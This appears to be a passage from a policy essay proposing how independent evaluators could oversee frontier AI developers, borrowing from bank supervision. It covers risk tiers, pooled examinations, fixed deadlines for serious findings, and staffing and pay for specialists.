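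Anthropic proposed something similar for AI in June 2026 in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignment would prevent "evaluator shopping". The six companies could adopt the assignment rule under the accord without waiting for a law, for example by letting the task force draw the auditor's name from an agreed list.

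### Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the labs

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns to legislation, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

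Compared with the accord, this would fix the most obvious weakness in METR's position, because a developer couldn't withdraw access that the law requires. Evaluations would also carry the authority that METR's lack, because the government could block training based on a finding. The waiting period would give evaluators more time, since a team of 20 has about 1,300 person-days in 90 days, compared with about 430 in the 30 days of the voluntary federal framework.

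Evaluators' independence depends heavily on who employs them. Examiners stationed at large banks are public employees who answer to their agency. Evaluators from a private body could depend on the developer's goodwill if the developer could ask for a different body the next year. Congress could greatly reduce that risk by combining the November plan with the June plan's assignment system and ban on financial ties.

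The main criticism is that a leading company is proposing the rules for its own industry. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects from the opposite direction. He agrees that commercial pressure can drive companies to take more risk, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Both have a point about motive. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason for someone else to draft the thresholds and fees, but a weak argument against embedded evaluators, who would have access to Anthropic's records as well as its rivals'.

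### Four design choices

**The evaluator, not the developer, should set each deployment's risk tier.** Some of the seven large banks in the OCC's review rated their AI models low risk and had an incentive to do so. A developer has the same incentive, and under New York's law it writes the framework that the state will hold it to. Each developer could send the evaluator a monthly list of its deployments, with the tools, safeguards and computing time of each. Any deployment that can change the developer's own code or monitoring would start in the top tier, and the developer would have to persuade the evaluator to lower it. Checking the deployments would take about nine full-time staff, assuming six developers with 40 deployments each and two days per deployment every quarter. Starting deployments in the top tier would also put some harmless tools through unnecessary tests. Banks disputed prescriptive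 tiering when the PRA consulted on it, and Amodei's defence of flexibility in Anthropic's own framework suggests that developers would too.

**One body should examine the developer on behalf of everyone who uses its models.** If 1,000 banks each spent a week of staff time examining the same rented language model, they would use about 23 years of staff time without seeing the developer's records. Ten evaluators with full access for three months would use two and a half years, and could share their report with bank supervisors and other agencies. The evaluators' right of access should cover unreleased models and contractors' use, where the gap in Anthropic's filters went unnoticed. Each bank would still have to test the tools it connects to the model.

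The main drawback of this access is the security risk, since an agency that holds developers' secrets becomes a target for spies, as Wills acknowledges. Evaluators can reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and taking no copies. Developers may also object that direct examination discourages them from serving regulated customers, as the NCUA's chairman argued about suppliers to credit unions.

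**A serious finding should have a deadline and a consequence fixed in advance.** At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had to make a new case for each escalation, and the bank failed before they had finished. For an AI developer, a serious finding still open after 60 days could automatically freeze the deployment at its current scale and permissions. An official could waive the freeze only by signing a written reason that an inspector general can read. If evaluators make 40 serious findings a year, a tenth are wrong, and half of the wrong ones are still in dispute at the deadline, two deployments a year would face an unjustified freeze. A fast appeal, decided within about two weeks, would limit the damage. DNB's defeat over bunq's methods is a good reason to include one.

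Automatic consequences could also make evaluators reluctant to write findings, as the higher standard of proof apparently did at the Federal Reserve. Publishing the number of findings and waivers would help outsiders notice if that happened. The OCC and the FDIC have moved in the opposite direction with their narrower rule on MRAs. Sacks, who considers "unnecessary" rules "the biggest threat to innovation in America", would presumably oppose automatic consequences for AI too.

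**The agency should hire its specialists before its powers take effect, and pay them outside the normal government scale.** New York had one full-time employee in its AI office three months before its law was due to take effect. In the hypothetical budget, paying the 60 pooled specialists $700,000 each instead of $300,000 costs an extra $24 million a year, which the developers' fees would cover. The specialists should move between developers to limit capture and let the agency compare the companies, as the Federal Reserve's pooled experts do with the largest banks. Wills thinks governments can attract some talented people on lower pay because the job lets them make decisions that matter. Tarullo would rely more on AI tools. The agency could do both, but it needs some of the specialists first to check the tools.
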